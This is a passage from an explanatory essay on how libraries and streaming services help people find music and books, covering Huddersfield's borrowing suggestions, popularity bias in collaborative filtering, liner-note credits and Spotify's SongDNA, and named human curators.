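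Borrowing is still concentrated on a small share of the collection. In the 1960s the engineer Richard Trueswell found that about 20% of the books in the American research libraries he studied accounted for about 80% of the loans. In the Deezer data, about 1% of the artists accounted for 75% of the plays. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts books and the other artists, and librarians had already left out most published books. Trueswell's figure is also a poor guide to how people borrow music from public libraries, because he studied research libraries.

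Some public libraries select music by local musicians. In the 2010s the Seattle Public Library opened PlayBack, an online collection of albums by musicians from the Seattle area. Musicians submit recordings, and library staff and local music experts choose among them. An unknown band doesn't need an existing audience to get in, an advantage that Australian musicians say they lack on Spotify. The collection makes more music available to the city, but its effect on what people hear depends on how many of them use it.

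### Why libraries forget what people borrow

Many libraries delete the record of who borrowed an item once it comes back. A list of someone's loans can reveal an illness or a plan to leave a marriage, and librarians have long treated it as confidential. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 made it easier for the FBI to demand library records, and some libraries responded by keeping fewer of them.

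A library without borrowing histories can't base suggestions on them. It also can't tell whether the range of music its borrowers choose is growing or shrinking, which is one reason there is no library equivalent of the Spotify and Deezer studies.

Suggestions don't always require a history, however. BibTip, developed at the University of Karlsruhe in Germany, records which titles people look at during the same visit to the online catalogue and links those that often occur together. Sen, Wakeling and colleagues (2012) report in *Readers who borrowed this also borrowed* that users of the prototype rated its suggestions 4.21 out of 5 on average. The ratings don't measure whether the suggestions led anyone to borrow more widely.

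### Borrowing suggestions at Huddersfield

The University of Huddersfield, in England, did keep its loan records. *Huddersfield University makes its library usage data freely available* (Schmoller, 2008) quotes the university as saying that its catalogue had recommended books since 2005. By late 2008 the recommendations drew on just under 3 million loans over 13 years. Students could also look up their own borrowing histories. The library writer Lorcan Dempsey noticed the "people who have borrowed this have also borrowed" feature in the university's test catalogue in January 2006.

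The system is a simple form of collaborative filtering. When someone looks at a book in the catalogue, the software finds everyone who has borrowed it and counts how often each title appears among their other loans. According to Sen and colleagues, it shows the three most common titles first, with an option to see more.

Dave Pattern, the library's systems manager, presented the results in a 2011 talk, *If you want to get laid, go to college*, named after a Frank Zappa joke that recommends the library to anyone who wants an education. The average number of items borrowed was between 16.5 and 17.6 in each year from 2000 to 2005, and between 18.4 and 19.5 from 2006 to 2009. The average rose 11% between the two periods, from 17.10 to 18.92.

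The timing fits, but the suggestions weren't the only new feature. Pattern's slides also describe search suggestions, lists of new books for each course and suggestions based on a student's own recent loans. Changes in student numbers, courses or loan rules could have raised borrowing too.

The average could mislead if it covers only students who borrowed something, because many never borrow. Pattern found that 15% of students who graduated with a first, the top class of British degree, and 34% of those with a third had never taken out a book. An average of borrowers alone would rise if light borrowers stopped coming, even if nobody borrowed more. The podcast trial's average among listeners similarly depended on who chose to listen.

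Comparing Huddersfield with other universities would have dealt with some of these problems. Sen and colleagues checked 118 universities and found only one other whose catalogue used collaborative filtering, so they had plenty of libraries to compare over the same ten years. They write that borrowing had risen significantly but that "further analysis is required" to gauge the system's effect. The Digital Curation Centre, a British organisation that advises on research data, was similarly cautious. After seeing Pattern's graphs at a workshop, it wrote that the trend was "apparently" upward after the suggestions arrived.

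#### More loans are not a wider range

Students who borrow more books may still borrow the same kinds. Pattern also charted how many different titles the library lent each year, which is closer to collective diversity. But this number tends to grow with the number of loans, just as people who play more music hear more artists. It can also grow when the university admits more students or buys more books, and it doesn't measure the range of any one student's borrowing.

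The method could even concentrate borrowing. Suppose that of 40 people who borrowed a book on bridge design, 20 also borrowed a guide to essay writing and 12 borrowed a little-known book on suspension cables. The essay guide ranks first, but half of all students have borrowed it, so it would rank first for almost any book in the library.

Dividing by each title's total number of borrowers corrects for this. If 8,000 people have borrowed the essay guide and 15 the book on cables, their scores are 20 / 8,000 = 0.0025 and 12 / 15 = 0.8, so the specialist book ranks much higher. A later project for British research libraries, which Pattern helped with, included this correction in its ranking and set a minimum number of shared borrowers for any suggestion. A high minimum removes coincidental matches, but also rarely borrowed books. If the minimum is 15, a book that only 14 people have ever borrowed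 can never appear.

In December 2008 the university published much of its loan data for anyone to use, covering more than 80,000 titles. Arcadia Project's *Free book usage data* (2008) reprints the announcement, in which Pattern challenges every other library to consider doing the same and stresses that the data are aggregated and anonymised. Even if all 3 million loans had been of these titles, each would have gone out, on average, fewer than 38 times in 13 years, or about three times a year.

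The university left out items with few loans and items without an ISBN, the standard book number, and estimated that the published data made up about 70% of its loan data. Because the least borrowed books are missing, a Gini coefficient calculated from the published data would understate how concentrated borrowing was.

### Few catalogues followed

Sen and colleagues looked at the online catalogues of 118 universities and 211 local councils in Britain. Only 17 of the 329 offered recommendations, and five of those used collaborative filtering. Eight of the 17 used software that listed newly acquired items on the subject of a search. Such a list has no popularity bias because it ignores borrowing, but it can't lead a reader far from the subject they searched for.

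In *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation*, Wilten, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for public library catalogues that shows a borrower several rows of up to 15 books, like a set of personal shelves. Each row is devoted to a genre, subject, author or recurring event. The software picks the genres, subjects and authors that are most common among the borrower's five latest loans and the five books it predicts they would most like. When it runs out of predictions for a row, it adds matching books from the rest of the collection.

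Wilten and colleagues say that rows alone don't make recommendations more diverse, so they added further steps to vary the books. A physical shelf doesn't need these steps because nobody arranges it around one borrower's last five loans.

They tested the prototype on past loans by checking whether it could predict books held back from its training data. Exact matches were rare because a library has so many more books than any one person borrows, so they also gave credit for similar books, using a score from 0 to 1 in which genre and age group count double. Compared with a Harry Potter book, another Harry Potter book scores close to 1, while a cookery book for adults scores only 1/8, for being the same type of item. A suggestion that led a fantasy reader to take up cooking would therefore count as almost a complete failure. Wilten and colleagues measured diversity separately for this reason,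 but no test on past loans can show which unfamiliar books people would have borrowed if someone had suggested them.

### What record sleeves carried

An LP sleeve or CD booklet may name the musicians and their instruments, the composers, the producer and the recording engineer, and give the place and dates of the sessions. Many jazz and classical records also have an essay. Bill Evans, the main pianist on Miles Davis's *Kind of Blue* (1959), wrote the essay for that album, in which he compares the band's improvising to a Japanese style of painting where the artist can't correct a brushstroke.

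The album's credits name seven players, several of whom led records of their own. Davis plays trumpet, with Cannonball Adderley and John Coltrane on saxophones, Evans on piano, Paul Chambers on bass and Jimmy Cobb on drums. Wynton Kelly replaces Evans on one track. A listener who looks for Coltrane in a record shop will find *Giant Steps*, which was recorded mostly in the same year, also with Chambers on bass, and is much faster and denser than *Kind of Blue*. A listener who looks for Adderley will find *Somethin' Else*, with Davis as a guest.

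Evans's trio album *Sunday at the Village Vanguard* (1961) has Scott LaFaro on bass. LaFaro also plays on Ornette Coleman's *Free Jazz*, in which two quartets improvise together for 37 minutes with little agreed in advance. In three steps, the listener has gone from one of the most popular jazz albums ever made to one that many jazz fans find hard to listen to.

A recommender might never make that connection. It would more likely suggest Dave Brubeck's *Time Out*, also from 1959, which has no musicians in common with *Kind of Blue* but probably has many of the same listeners.

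| | Link through a shared musician | Link through shared listeners |
|---|---|---|
| What creates it | two records name the same person | many people play both records |
| A record nobody has played yet | has its links from the first day | has none until people play it |
| A little-known record | as easy to reach as a famous one, if its credits are complete | hard to reach, because it has few listeners |
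| Music from another scene | within reach only if a player crossed over | within reach if the same people like both |
| Typical error | a missing or wrong credit | a hit that appears next to everything |

Credits and shared audiences each lead to music that the other misses. A shared audience would connect a Malian guitarist to a Texan blues band even though they have never met and no credit links them. Credits also favour busy musicians. Chambers recorded with dozens of bandleaders, so anyone who follows names at random will keep finding his, and will mostly stay among the musicians who worked in New York at the time.

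Credits can be wrong too. The album names Davis as the composer of "Blue in Green", but Evans said that he had written it.

Liner notes helped listeners find other records but didn't make those records any cheaper. At $10 an album, *Kind of Blue* and the four records above would have cost $50, as much as five months of Spotify in 2014. Anyone who wanted to hear them for less needed a library or a friend with a large collection. Listeners in the Spotify panel who had been buying music played many more artists once an extra one cost them nothing, so the price of albums probably stopped many people from following the credits far.

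### Credits on streaming services

Early streaming services showed the title, artist and cover but usually not the credits printed in an album's liner notes. When Spotify first added songwriter and producer credits in 2018, the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, welcomed the change. Its article *Spotify moves list producer songwriter credits* points out that LPs and CDs had always included this information. It also predicts, without offering data, that accurate credits will lead to more discovery because keen fans look for other work by the same people.

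In November 2025 Spotify expanded its song credits and announced two related features for paying subscribers. One of them, About the Song, provides short third-party accounts of a song's origins and influence, according to MusicRow's *Spotify expands song credits, introduces SongDNA, About the song* (2025). It is the nearest equivalent to the sleeve essay, though an essay like Evans's was written by someone who was present at the recording.

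The other feature, SongDNA, lists a song's writers, producers and other collaborators, the recordings it samples and the covers it inspired. Spotify began releasing it worldwide in March 2026, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Spotify launches SongDNA to surface samples and song credits*. Listeners scroll down from a supported song to the SongDNA card and tap a name to see that person's other work. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify launches SongDNA in beta for Premium subscribers*, Spotify's example was a chain of collaborators linking Harry Styles to Wu-Tang Clan through John Mayer and the bass player Pino Palladino.

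This improves on the record sleeve in one respect, because listeners can play the next record immediately at no extra cost. Samples may also lead people to less similar music than shared musicians do. A listener could go from A Tribe Called Quest's "Can I Kick It?", a hip-hop track from 1990, to the 1972 rock song it samples, Lou Reed's "Walk on the Wild Side".

The features depend on what record labels supply. In Spotify's *Spotlighting the people, connections, and stories behind your music*, the producer Mike Dean says that labels often leave out assistant engineers, additional producers and mastering engineers, and that early in his career "people discovered me through the credits long before the internet was popular". This is good evidence that some people read credits, but they may well have been musicians and others in the business looking for a producer to hire.

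There is little public evidence on how many subscribers open the new cards or what they play afterwards. Counting the people who open a card would not show whether it broadens their listening, because someone can read that Palladino played on a song and then go back to the same playlist. A better measure would be how many plays start from a name on the card and how different those songs are from the person's usual listening. Even this could overstate the cards' effect, because the people who look up a bass player are probably the ones who already explore most.

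### Curators with names

Laura Fisher, an analyst at MIDiA Research, argues that dedicated fans are turning back to people who choose music and explain their choices. The music industry site Hypebot republished her article in July 2026 as *Yes, Human Curation Still Matters for Real Fans*. Fisher writes that streaming first appealed to people who enjoyed searching for records, but passive listeners soon outnumbered them and services adapted to the majority. The playlist then became the main way to listen, and songs lost the context that radio hosts and record sleeves had given them.

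Her examples include a few from outside radio. In the United States, Spotify now films the people who compile its *New Music Friday* playlist as they explain their picks. The online station NTS has worked with the Swedish company Atonemo on a small screenless player that connects to a speaker and plays NTS's channels and mixes by default. One of Atonemo's founders calls this "omakase listening", after the Japanese custom of letting the chef decide what to serve.

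Fisher argues from examples, not a survey. She mentions stronger audience figures for BBC Radio 6 Music in the latest quarter, but one station's good quarter could have many causes. New products show only that companies expect demand. Her claim is about dedicated fans, who she says are a minority.

A named curator also doesn't guarantee variety. The films add context to *New Music Friday* without changing which songs are on it, and everyone who watches them gets the same picks. A fan who lets an ambient specialist choose may learn a great deal about ambient music but hear nothing else. NTS has many hosts with different tastes, so a listener who leaves its player on all day will probably hear a wider range than one who follows a single host.
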